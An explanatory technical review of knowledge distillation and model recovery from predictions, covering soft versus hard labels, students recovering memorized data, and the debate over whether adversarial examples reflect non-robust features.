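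In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied the internal features behind such agreement. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each network, they found the 50 directions along which the last hidden layer's activations varied most. They counted directions in different networks as the same feature if their values on the test images were strongly correlated. More networks had learned the features that appeared in more images. Networks that shared more features tended to make more of the same mistakes.

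Jiang and colleagues turned these observations into a simplified theory for two classes. Suppose that a class has t possible features, an input contains n of them, and a model has learned c of them. The model classifies the input correctly if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and otherwise it guesses. Its expected accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\binom{t-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{t}{n}$$

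where the ratio is the chance that the model has learned none of the input's features. In the paper's main settings, 70% of inputs have common features, with t = 20, n = 5 and c = 7. The other 30% have rare ones, with t = 180, n = 10 and c = 3. The formula gives an accuracy of about 96% on the first kind of input and 58% on the second, or 84% overall.

According to this theory, networks share mistakes partly because they learn the same common features and miss the same rare ones, which can happen even when neither network trained on the other's labels. In the experiments, at least 35% of the mistakes made by any two networks were the same, far more than chance would produce. Pairs that shared few features also varied widely in how many mistakes they had in common. Overlap in errors is therefore only a rough measure of whether a student has learned its teacher's features.

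## How many predictions it takes to recover a model

A teacher's label for an input depends on the teacher's weights, so each label gives some information about those weights. With enough labels, there may be only one set of weights that fits them all. A student that fits all the labels will then match its teacher on every input, including unlabelled ones. The number of labels needed depends on the kind of model and on whether the labels are soft or hard, and in the simplest case two are enough.

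### A teacher with two weights

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the teacher sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. It multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by −1, then adds the results to get a single logit. The output is A if the logit is positive and B if it is negative. The student doesn't have access to the teacher's weights, w = (3, −1).

The student asks for the teacher's logits at two inputs. At (1, 1) the logit is 2, and at (1, −1) it is 4. This gives two equations:

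$$w_1 + w_2 = 2, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 4$$

Adding them gives $w_1 = 3$, and subtracting them gives $w_2 = -1$. The student now has the teacher's exact weights.

Soft labels work just as well, because with two classes the logit equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of class A. At a temperature of 1, the teacher's probabilities for these inputs are 88.1% and 98.2%. Even if the teacher rounded them to 88% and 98%, the student would get weights of about (2.94, −0.95), which are within about half a degree of the right direction.

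Hard labels reveal much less. Both inputs belong to class A, so the student learns only that $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$ are positive. Any direction within 45 degrees of (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. Labels at two more inputs narrow the range:

| Inputs labelled so far | New hard labels | Directions still possible | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | A and A | −45° to 45° | 90° |
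| also (0, 1) | B | −45° to 0° | 45° |
| also (1, 2) | A | −26.6° to 0° | about 27° |

The true direction is −18.4°. More hard labels would narrow the range, but a finite number can never reduce it to a single direction. They also can't determine the length of w, which controls how confident the teacher's predictions are, because weights of (6, −2) would produce the same hard labels.

The inputs in this calculation don't have to belong to either class. If the teacher separates cats from dogs using two measurements, its logit at (0, 1) limits what its weights can be even if no animal has those measurements. Similarly, a digit classifier's predictions on pictures of clothing could provide information about the classifier. But the two inputs can't be multiples of each other. The logits at (1, 1) and (2, 2) are 2 and 4, which give the same equation for the weights.

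### Fewer labels than weights

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers with d weights. Their student starts with all its weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on soft labels for n random inputs. Its weights approach

$$\hat{w} = \begin{cases} w_* & \text{if } n \ge d \\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_* & \text{if } n < d \end{cases}$$

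where $w_*$ is the teacher's weights and X is a matrix with the training inputs as its columns. With at least d soft labels, the student recovers the teacher exactly. With fewer, it learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the training inputs, which is the part of $w_*$ that lies in the directions those inputs cover. In every other direction its weights stay at zero, because no training example gives them a push.

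In the example above, a student with only the soft label at (1, 1) would learn the weights (1, 1). Its logit is correct at that input, but at (1, −1) it computes 0 instead of the teacher's 4. Its weights point 63 degrees away from the teacher's. The two would still disagree on only 35% of inputs spread evenly over all directions, compared with half for a student that guessed.

By the same reasoning, if the training inputs point in random directions, a student trained on n soft labels recovers on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of $w_*$. When d is large, the cosine of the angle between student and teacher is therefore about √(n/d). The share of new inputs on which they disagree is that angle divided by 180 degrees.

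| Soft labels, as a share of d | Angle between student and teacher | Agreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72° | 60% |
| 50% | 45° | 75% |
| 90% | 18° | 90% |
| 100% | 0° | 100% |

A student with a tenth of the labels it needs for exact recovery already agrees with its teacher noticeably more often than chance. Students can learn faster from real data than from inputs that point in random directions. Phuong and Lampert show that disagreement falls faster when most inputs lie close to the direction of the teacher's weights.

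Something similar happens in very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models because their weights change so little in training. According to *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020), the change in the student's weights is again a projection, this time onto features of the training inputs. In the paper's experiments, the student's disagreement with the teacher fell as a power of the number of inputs, and it fell faster when the student trained on soft labels alone.

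A student that matches its teacher more closely isn't always more accurate. Phuong and Lampert's student gets closer to its teacher, on average, with every input added. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) instead measure error against the true answers. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and assume the teacher's training data are no longer available. A student trained on the teacher's predictions for new inputs can do much worse than the teacher. But an optimally weighted combination of the two models' predictions is more accurate than the teacher at almost every strength of the two models' penalties, even when the new inputs come from a different distribution. Finding the right weighting requires a small set of true labels. Adding inputs can also make this combination less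 accurate, which couldn't happen if the only goal were to match the teacher.

### How much more a soft label carries

Adding classes widens the gap in information between soft and hard labels. With c classes, a soft label contains c − 1 independent numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1, while a hard label carries at most log₂ c bits. For a thousand classes, that is 999 numbers compared with about 10 bits.

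A linear classifier needs more weights as the number of classes c grows, but each soft label contains proportionally more probabilities. About d soft labels are therefore enough for exact recovery whether there are ten classes or a thousand. The number of hard labels needed for a given precision rises, because the number of weights grows much faster than log₂ c, the maximum number of bits a hard label can carry.

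In practice, a soft label is less informative than a list of exact numbers, because computers store probabilities with limited precision and a student trained for a limited time doesn't fit them perfectly. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) compares hard and soft labels, including soft labels derived from people's judgements. The two kinds provide similar amounts of information when there are many examples and few classes. Even so, soft labels become increasingly preferable as the number of classes rises or the number of labelled examples falls.

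Enough hard labels can also make up for how little information each one carries. In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) trained students on hard labels from a teacher with far more weights than its own training data required. When the teacher labeled a very large set of new inputs, a student could outperform models trained in more traditional ways. This fits Wallace's results, in which hard labels for 18,768 photographs or 60,000 pictures of clothing were enough to train a useful student.

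### Teachers that memorized random labels

On ordinary data, a student and its teacher may agree only because both have found the same patterns. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed the patterns by assigning random classes to random inputs and training a teacher until it had memorized the pairs. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for a share ρ of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The student's inputs carried no information about the classes of the others, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the teacher's soft labels.

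A small demonstration used points in a plane, each belonging to one of 20 classes. Students trained on the classes of 60% of the points got about 6% of the remaining points right, close to the 5% expected from guessing. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same points got about 66% right.

A linear teacher with two classes makes the thresholds easy to see. Behrens and Zdeborová used inputs of d = 1,600 numbers and gave the student the teacher's logits directly. The results depend on ρ and on α = n/d, the number of memorized pairs divided by the number of weights:

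| Threshold | Value of α | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most pairs the teacher can memorize | 2 in theory, 1.96 measured | A linear classifier can't fit more random labels than this |
| Fewest pairs that let the student identify the teacher | 1/ρ | The student then has as many logits as there are weights |

When ρ was 0.8, the predicted threshold for identification was 1.25. At about 1.26, the student got at least 99% of the held-out pairs right. That corresponds to a teacher that memorized 2,016 pairs and a student that received logits for 1,613 of them, 13 more than the number of weights, and correctly classified nearly all of the other 403. Keeping data out of a student's training set therefore doesn't necessarily keep it private.

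The student can learn something before it reaches the threshold. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose steadily as α increased, and with a large enough α and ρ it passed 55% before full recovery. Once α goes above about 2, the student may still recover the teacher, but the teacher itself gets some pairs wrong. Perfect recovery of the memorized pairs therefore requires α to be between 1/ρ and 2, which means the student has to see at least half of the pairs.

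In an earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (2025), Behrens found the same effect in real data with randomized labels. The effect also appeared when students trained on the similarities between the teacher's internal representations of different inputs, which requires access to more than the teacher's predictions.

### Temperature and the small entries of a soft label

When students train on probabilities instead of logits, the results depend strongly on the temperature. Near zero, soft labels become hard labels, and at extremely high temperatures the differences between the probabilities vanish. Many of the experiments used a temperature of 20.

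In a control experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová gave each input a soft label that the teacher had produced for a different input of the same class. The largest probability still belonged to the right class, but the other probabilities were no longer related to that input. The amount of data at which this shuffling stopped students from learning the classes depended on the temperature. Behrens and Zdeborová conclude that a low temperature mainly trains the student to recover classes, while a high temperature trains it to match the teacher's whole function.

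They also tested which parts of a soft label matter, using teachers and students with one hidden layer and 100 classes. Setting the smallest of the 100 probabilities to zero seriously harmed students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher, and removing 10 or 50 harmed them more. In another test, they removed every input of one class from the student's training set but left that class's probabilities in the soft labels for the remaining inputs, and the student still did well on that class. When they instead kept the inputs but deleted the class's probabilities from the other classes' soft labels, accuracy on the class collapsed. Hinton and colleagues' student, which learned to recognize 3s without training on any, relied on the same kind of information.

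Deleting even a single probability does damage partly because the test sets that probability to zero. At a temperature of 20, the smallest of 100 probabilities may not be very small, so the student is trained on a false target that gives no probability to a class to which the teacher gave some.

A fairer way to shorten a soft label is to ignore the missing entries and compare the student and teacher only on those that remain. Engineers commonly do this with language models. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) calculated how many entries determine the rest. A language model computes the logits for its whole vocabulary from d hidden activations, so if we know the weights of its last layer, d logits are enough to recover the others. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 removes one equation, which raises the number of entries needed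 to d + 1. For the seven teachers they tested, d + 1 ranges from 2,049 to 8,193, and with at least that many entries they could recover the full soft label almost exactly. The published methods they list keep between 10 and 128 entries, which is about 14 to 500 times too few. In their training runs, however, this shortfall made less difference than the choice of teacher and student.

Small entries can also be misleading. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that ignoring unlikely classes may lose the structure of the teacher's internal representations, but matching their probabilities closely may teach the student noise. Hinton and colleagues had the same worry about very negative logits.

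### Sudden recovery in networks with a hidden layer

Behrens and Zdeborová repeated the memorization experiment with networks that had one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the network non-linear. Each input had 1,000 numbers, and there were 100 classes.

When the teacher had memorized 25,000 pairs, the student memorized its own share of them, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose gradually as that share grew. When the teacher had memorized 100,000 pairs, the student's accuracy on the held-out pairs fell slowly at first as its share grew, and then its accuracy on both its own pairs and the held-out ones jumped to 100%.

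The same jump appeared while a single student was training on 65% of the 100,000 pairs. Just before the jump, the student's accuracy on its own training pairs was close to that of a student trained on shuffled soft labels. This suggests that the student had learned what soft labels for each class typically look like but not yet how the teacher responds to particular inputs. Behrens and Zdeborová propose that the student can end up either memorizing the soft labels it has or matching the teacher's function everywhere.

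Counting equations doesn't explain the difference. These networks have about 550,000 weights. A student trained on 65% of the smaller set of 25,000 pairs would get 16,250 soft labels with 99 independent numbers each, or about 1.6 million numbers. That would be more than enough for a linear model. The difficulty in the non-linear case therefore seems to be finding the teacher's weights by training, even when the labels contain enough information to determine them. Network size does matter, though. When Behrens and Zdeborová changed the width of both hidden layers, the results for different widths matched once they divided the number of pairs by the width, although they ran each of those experiments only once.

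Recent theory predicts similar jumps. Physicists and mathematicians have calculated how well the best possible student could do when it has the same architecture as a teacher with random weights. If the hidden layer's width is proportional to the number of inputs, d, the network has on the order of d² weights. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives a formula for the lowest achievable error when the hidden units of such a network square their inputs and the number of labels also grows as d².

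For other kinds of hidden unit, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) finds two phases. With few labels, the student can recover only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, which let it predict some of the teacher's behaviour without having learned what any single hidden unit does. With enough labels, its hidden weights begin to line up with the teacher's. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that for some hidden units, such as those that use tanh, the error stays constant up to a critical number of labels and then drops suddenly.

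*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several hidden layers. The student's weights align with the teacher's first in the layers nearest the input, and deeper layers need more data. Within a layer, some units align before others. Deeper teachers are harder to learn. Depending on the teacher's weights, ordinary training can also get stuck on a worse solution even when there are enough labels for a better one. This would explain why the ReLU students sometimes memorized their labels instead of finding the teacher. But these teachers have random weights and the student is given their architecture, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be expected to carry over to trained networks.

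### Are linear models a special case?

Wallace wrote that information about the teacher is "leaked" into the labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that linear models make recovering a model look easier than it is. They wrote that labelling d + 1 random points is enough to recover a linear model, but not necessarily a deep network, because a deep network's VC dimension is far higher.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number k such that classifiers of this type can label some set of k inputs in every possible way. With two classes, there are 2ᵏ ways. The two-weight classifier in the example has a VC dimension of 2. Different weights can produce all four combinations of labels for (1, 1) and (1, −1), but for any three inputs, at least one of the eight combinations is impossible. A linear classifier with d weights has a VC dimension of d.

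A hard label with two classes carries at most one bit, so telling 2ᵏ possible models apart can take k labels or more. Deep networks can fit random labels for an entire training set, so their VC dimension is larger than the number of training examples. A network could match a teacher on all of those examples and still differ from it on many others.

The objection is right about complete recovery from hard labels. If anything, it understates how many a linear model needs, since the four hard labels in the example still left a range of 27 degrees. The claim about d + 1 points holds for soft labels. In Wallace's experiment with photographs, the student received 18,768 hard labels. These carry at most about 62,000 bits in total, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the labels couldn't have determined the teacher.

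But Wallace claimed only that his student had "somewhat" recovered the teacher's features, and partial recovery needs far fewer labels. Phuong and Lampert's linear student shows why. When it has fewer labels than weights, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and some of them disagree with the teacher on most new inputs. Gradient descent from zero finds the projection, which agrees with the teacher more often than not. A student's accuracy depends on which of the possible solutions training finds, and the VC dimension doesn't take that into account. Nobody has proved an equally simple result for deep networks, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

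Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is the most direct test. Each input was a sequence of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, and each had one of 1,000 random classes. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences. Students trained on its soft labels for part of this set and then classified the rest:

| Share of sequences the student trained on | Accuracy on the held-out sequences |
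|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Chance | 0.1% |

The student with the smallest share had only 1,200 soft labels, or about 1.2 million numbers. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has more than 100 million weights, so the labels contained far too few numbers to determine all the teacher's weights. The student still did about 200 times better than chance on classes that it could have learned only through the teacher. No student fully recovered the teacher in any of the settings tested. The teacher and student both started from pre-trained models of the same architecture, which may have made the transfer easier. The experiment also doesn't show what hard labels would have achieved.

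Complete recovery is also possible with ReLU networks, which aren't linear. Students reached 100% accuracy on pairs that the teacher had memorized but the students had never seen. However, these students had the same architecture as the teacher, with only one hidden layer, and trained on tens of thousands of soft labels.

Whether the teacher has learned a general rule also affects what a student recovers. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. When the teacher had fully learned the rule, a student trained on soft labels for 30% of the teacher's examples, at a temperature of 10, could solve new sums after a few epochs. A student with more examples but a lower temperature first memorized them and learned the rule only much later, as the teacher had.

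A repeat of this experiment used ordinary networks with two hidden layers, including teachers that had memorized sums without learning to add. At high temperatures, students of these teachers did better on sums held out from their training that the teacher had memorized than on sums that neither had seen. The soft labels had passed on the teacher's memorized answers and even kept the students from learning to add.

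Recovery depends on more than the number of consistent labels, though. Engstrom and colleagues cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. In Nakkiran's next-class experiment, the network recovered much less than Wallace's even though Nakkiran had 50,000 labelled images, more than twice as many, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference.

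## Adversarial examples as labels from a trained model

The content of the changes to the images seems to matter more. Nakkiran was testing an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They proposed that standard adversarial changes fool a network because they add faint but real evidence for the wrong class. If they're right, an adversarial example with its wrong label is useful training data for another network.

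### Robust and non-robust features

To separate robust features from non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues suppose that an adversary may add a small change δ to each input, chosen from a set Δ of allowed changes. A useful feature f is robust if it still correlates with the correct label y when the adversary picks the most damaging change for every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

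A feature that is useful on ordinary inputs but fails this test is non-robust. The shape of a dog's ears would normally be robust, while a texture too faint for people to notice might not be.

Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. A feature lowers the training loss if it predicts the label, whether or not an adversary could reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expected ordinary classifiers to rely on many non-robust features, and adversarial examples to work by reversing them.

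### Two training sets with wrong labels

To test this, they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. They chose a target class for each training image, then altered the image in 100 small steps to make the network more likely to predict that class. They labelled each altered image with its target class and trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels.

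The change to an image could be at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 3,072 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly across the image shifts each value by about 0.009, or just over 2 of the usual 255 brightness levels. People still see the original object, so nearly all the labels look wrong to them.

The two training sets differed in how the researchers chose the targets. For one, they picked each target at random from all the classes, so about one label in ten was still right on CIFAR-10. For the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer". They also built both sets from Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks had these accuracies on unaltered test images:

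| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class figures are more impressive than they look, because a network that learned to recognize the objects in that training set would label every cat a deer and get 0% of the test set right. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the alterations that often outweighed the visible object. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary images fairly well, and that adversarial changes can reverse features that are useful on those images.

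Other researchers have repeated the result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports accuracy well above chance for both CIFAR-10 sets. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki used a different architecture and got 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with the next class as the target. Their random targets never included the true class, so the correct labels in the original set can't be the main reason that training on it worked.

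Ilyas and colleagues ran a related experiment that they compare to distillation. They first trained a robust teacher on adversarial examples with correct labels. Then, for each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the teacher's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image, and gave the altered image the training image's true label. A student trained normally on these altered images classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly. When an adversary could alter the test images by up to 0.5, the student classified 21.85% correctly, compared with 70.9% for the teacher and 0% for a normally trained network.

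The student therefore acquired some of its teacher's robustness from the images alone, although building them required access to the teacher's activations. The amount depends on the test. When an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 61.6% accuracy for a robust network and only 2.0% for a student of this kind.

### Wallace's objection and the reply

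Wallace offered another explanation for the random-target and next-class results. The alterations make the teacher's prediction match the wrong label, so the new network is a student learning from a trained model's errors. His own student networks had learned from such errors on unaltered images.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that only features could pass between networks with different architectures, which was "precisely our hypothesis too". They added that passing features would produce an accurate student only if those features were good for classification.

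Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence that shared features matter. They trained five architectures on the next-class set made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the true classes best were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. We'd expect this if some architectures learn non-robust features more like the ResNet-50's than others do, though five architectures are a small sample.

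The two explanations are largely compatible. In Wallace's version, the teacher's labels transmit its features, and in the other version, those features are also real patterns in the data. Whether the wrong labels are a teacher's ordinary errors or errors provoked by an adversary matters less than it first seems. Ordinary errors may even come from the same faint cues as adversarial ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust models classify better than standard models do, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images.

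The disagreement is about whether matching a teacher's predictions would be enough by itself to make a student accurate on new images. Suppose a teacher relies heavily on a pattern that happened to fit its training images but doesn't help classify new ones. An adversary could fool the teacher by adding that pattern, and a student that learned only the pattern would do badly on new images. But if enough labels could determine the teacher's whole function, as they can for a linear classifier, the student would also recover the teacher's useful features, even though the alterations contained none of them. We then couldn't use the student's accuracy to infer what the alterations contained.

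Engstrom and colleagues doubted that this could happen with deep networks because such networks have a high VC dimension, but their main evidence against it was Nakkiran's experiment.

### Robust features that leak into the labels

The labels in the random-target set were meant to be unrelated to the robust features, but the alterations can connect them slightly. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an adversary can move by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because a change of 0.1 can't reverse its sign.

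We can add a non-robust feature to the example. Its value is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by 0.1 too. If the label is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", a feature points to a label when their product is positive.

| Images and labels | Robust feature × label | Non-robust feature × label |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 1 | 0.05 |
| Altered images, random labels | 1.1 or −0.9, average 0.1 | 0.15 or 0.05, average 0.1 |
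| Altered images, opposite labels | −0.9 | 0.05 |

With random labels, the non-robust feature always points to the label. The robust feature does so only half the time, but on average it still points slightly toward the label, so a student can learn a little from it. With opposite labels, the two-class version of the next-class set, the robust feature always points away from the label, so a student that relies on it will learn it backwards.

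Goh (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each class, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, using the altered images and their target labels. The new classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test images right after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the next-class set.

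Goh presents the first figure as 23.5 points out of 88, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3%, not 88%, for random targets on CIFAR-10. If we use 63.3% and subtract the 10% expected by chance from both figures, robust features account for at least 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound, because features from a deep robust network might reveal more leakage. But his features only had to withstand changes of up to 0.25, half the limit that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, so some might not be robust to the larger changes.

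The next-class figure is below chance, as expected from the last row of the table. Goh found no evidence of leakage in the next-class set and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its students' 44% accuracy. This set is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis, even though its students are less accurate.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target method to five sets of medical and biological images. It treats accuracy above chance as proof that a student is using non-robust features alone, but Goh's result shows that a modest score could come from leakage. A next-class version would be a stricter test.

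### Alterations that teach almost nothing about the true classes

Nakkiran designed his alterations to fool one network but not ten others, so that they would contain nothing that networks in general classify as the next class.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that examples made for one network also fool others, but his hardly did. With a limit on the change to each pixel, standard adversarial examples made a newly trained network predict the target class 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for his. With a limit on the change to the whole image, the figures were 82.5% and 1.7%.

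A student trained on these alterations learned to name the next class instead of the true one, even though almost all its labels matched the teacher's predictions. A student could fit those labels in at least two ways, by recognizing the object and naming the next class or by responding to the altered pixels as the teacher did.

The student tends to learn whichever rule is easier. A ResNet-18 readily learns to recognize objects, while the teacher responded to these alterations in a way that ten other networks did not.

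This disproves a strong version of Wallace's explanation, in which any large set of a teacher's predictions is enough for a student to learn its features. Engstrom and colleagues are right that distillation by itself can't explain why standard alterations teach the true classes and Nakkiran's don't. But a weaker version could still be true, in which a student learns the teacher's cues when they are the easiest way to predict the teacher's labels. In Wallace's photographs, as in the example with two cues, whatever misled the teacher probably predicted the wrong label much better than the true class did.

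The experiment also doesn't settle whether Nakkiran's alterations contained useful features. With next-class labels, the visible object predicts every label perfectly, so a student could learn from the object and ignore any useful features in the alterations. Nakkiran doesn't report a version with random targets, where the object would no longer predict the label. If a student still learned nothing about the true classes in that version, that would be stronger evidence that the alterations contained no useful features.

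Even with standard alterations, the outcome of the competition varies a lot. Nakkiran's whole-image limit was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, yet his student got 33.2% of the true classes right and theirs got 43.7%. With a per-pixel limit, Kumano and colleagues' student got 51.5%, more than twice the 23.7% that Nakkiran's got. The three groups used different networks, and Nakkiran altered each image in only 10 steps. The next-class accuracy therefore depends on how easily a particular student learns from the alterations, as well as on how much useful information they contain.

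### Features, bugs and disputed definitions

Nakkiran concluded that adversarial examples can be "just bugs", meaning flaws in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. In a second experiment, he showed how such flaws can arise. He made images that were almost entirely black or white, added a little noise to the pixels and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. Some linear classifiers for this task would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of the images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its prediction on almost any test image. After one epoch, before it had memorized the wrong labels, the same network was robust.

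Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing the bugs would therefore not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations fit the pattern from the five architectures, since alterations that don't transfer to new networks also teach those networks little.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, judges that even the initial sceptics could not refute the experiments and instead replicated and extended them. This judgement is fair as a description of what standard alterations do. Nakkiran, however, calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data and differs only on other inputs.

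In another comment, Goh raised a similar problem: a feature could count as useful and non-robust just because it adds a robust cue, such as furriness, to a fragile pattern that predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but argued that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. An adversary would change the fragile pattern and leave the furriness, so a student trained on the next-class set would connect furriness with the wrong class and do badly on the test images.

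The useful features may not help with every kind of training, either. *Natural Jammers* cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features help only models trained to predict labels. If so, calling a feature "useful" means only that it helps with this kind of training, which is enough for feature distillation between classifiers.

### A geometric explanation

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the same experiment without dividing features into two kinds. They observe that natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and they picture this part as a thin surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

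In their account, training first pulls the boundary between two classes close to the whole surface. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An adversarial perturbation moves an image a short distance off the surface and across the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from natural images of every kind.

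Suppose that the two classes are cats and guacamole, and that a network answers "cat" for anything above its boundary. If the images lie at height 0 and the dimples are one unit deep, the experiment with opposite labels goes as follows:

| Original image | Teacher's boundary | Height after alteration | New label | Student's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, at height 0 | −1 | −2 | Guacamole | −1 |
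| Guacamole, at height 0 | +1 | +2 | Cat | +1 |

The student's boundary must lie above the altered cats, which are now labeled "guacamole". If the student's dimples are also one unit deep, its boundary is at −1, where the teacher's was. The original cats at height 0 are still above it, so the student classifies them as cats.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 by Shamir and colleagues support the general picture. The average distance from the test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then stopped falling. When they split an adversarial perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part accounted for almost all of the change in the prediction.

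The explanation of the wrong-label experiment depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the student's dimples are about as shallow as the teacher's, since dimples more than two units deep would put the original cats on the guacamole side. The second is that the student bends its boundary in the same direction as the teacher. The picture has only one direction off the surface, but real images have thousands, and Nakkiran's alterations may have moved images in directions that only one network used. Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples so often transfer between networks. Answering that would explain why standard alterations teach a new network so much.

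They say their account complements that of Ilyas and colleagues, with movements off the surface corresponding to non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another alternative based on superposition, the idea that a network stores more internal features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with each other.

### Proofs that a network can learn from the alterations

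Kumano and colleagues proved that learning from adversarial alterations is possible in a simplified setting with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The teacher has one hidden layer and trains for a very long time on N images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two have much in common. By an earlier theorem, it then gives the same answers as a linear classifier with the score

$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n\, \langle x_n, z \rangle$$

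Here $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ measures how similar a new input $z$ is to the training image $x_n$, and $\lambda_n$ is a positive weight. Each training image shifts the prediction toward its own class, and the shift is larger if the image resembles the new input.

If an adversary can change an image by at most ε, the most effective change towards a target label $t_n$ is

$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \rVert}$$

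The adversary uses the same pattern for every image, adding it for one target and subtracting it for the other. The pattern is a blend of all the teacher's training images, with one class counted positively and the other negatively. It contains everything the linear classifier uses to tell the classes apart, though it may look like noise to a person.

A student trained on the altered images then has the score

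$$G(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \mu_n}}_{\text{from the images}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\rVert}}_{\text{from the alterations}}$$

where the $\mu_n$ are the student's own positive weights. The part that comes from the alterations is a positive multiple of the teacher's score, so it always favours the teacher's answer. With random targets, the votes in the part from the images mostly cancel out. For typical inputs, that part shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the training set grows, while the part from the alterations shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With enough images, the student therefore agrees with the teacher on nearly every input. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few of the training images, whose wrong labels can still dominate.

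Opposite labels are harder, because the votes no longer cancel. Suppose for simplicity that all the weights are equal and that every image has length R. If S is the sum of $y_n\langle x_n, z\rangle$ over the training images, the student's score becomes

$$G(z) = -\frac{S}{N} + \frac{\varepsilon S}{R\sqrt{N}}$$

The student agrees with the teacher only if ε is greater than R/√N. With a smaller ε, it learns the reversed rule, much as Nakkiran's student learned the next-class rule. The threshold falls as the training set grows, because every altered image contains the same pattern while each original image appears only once.

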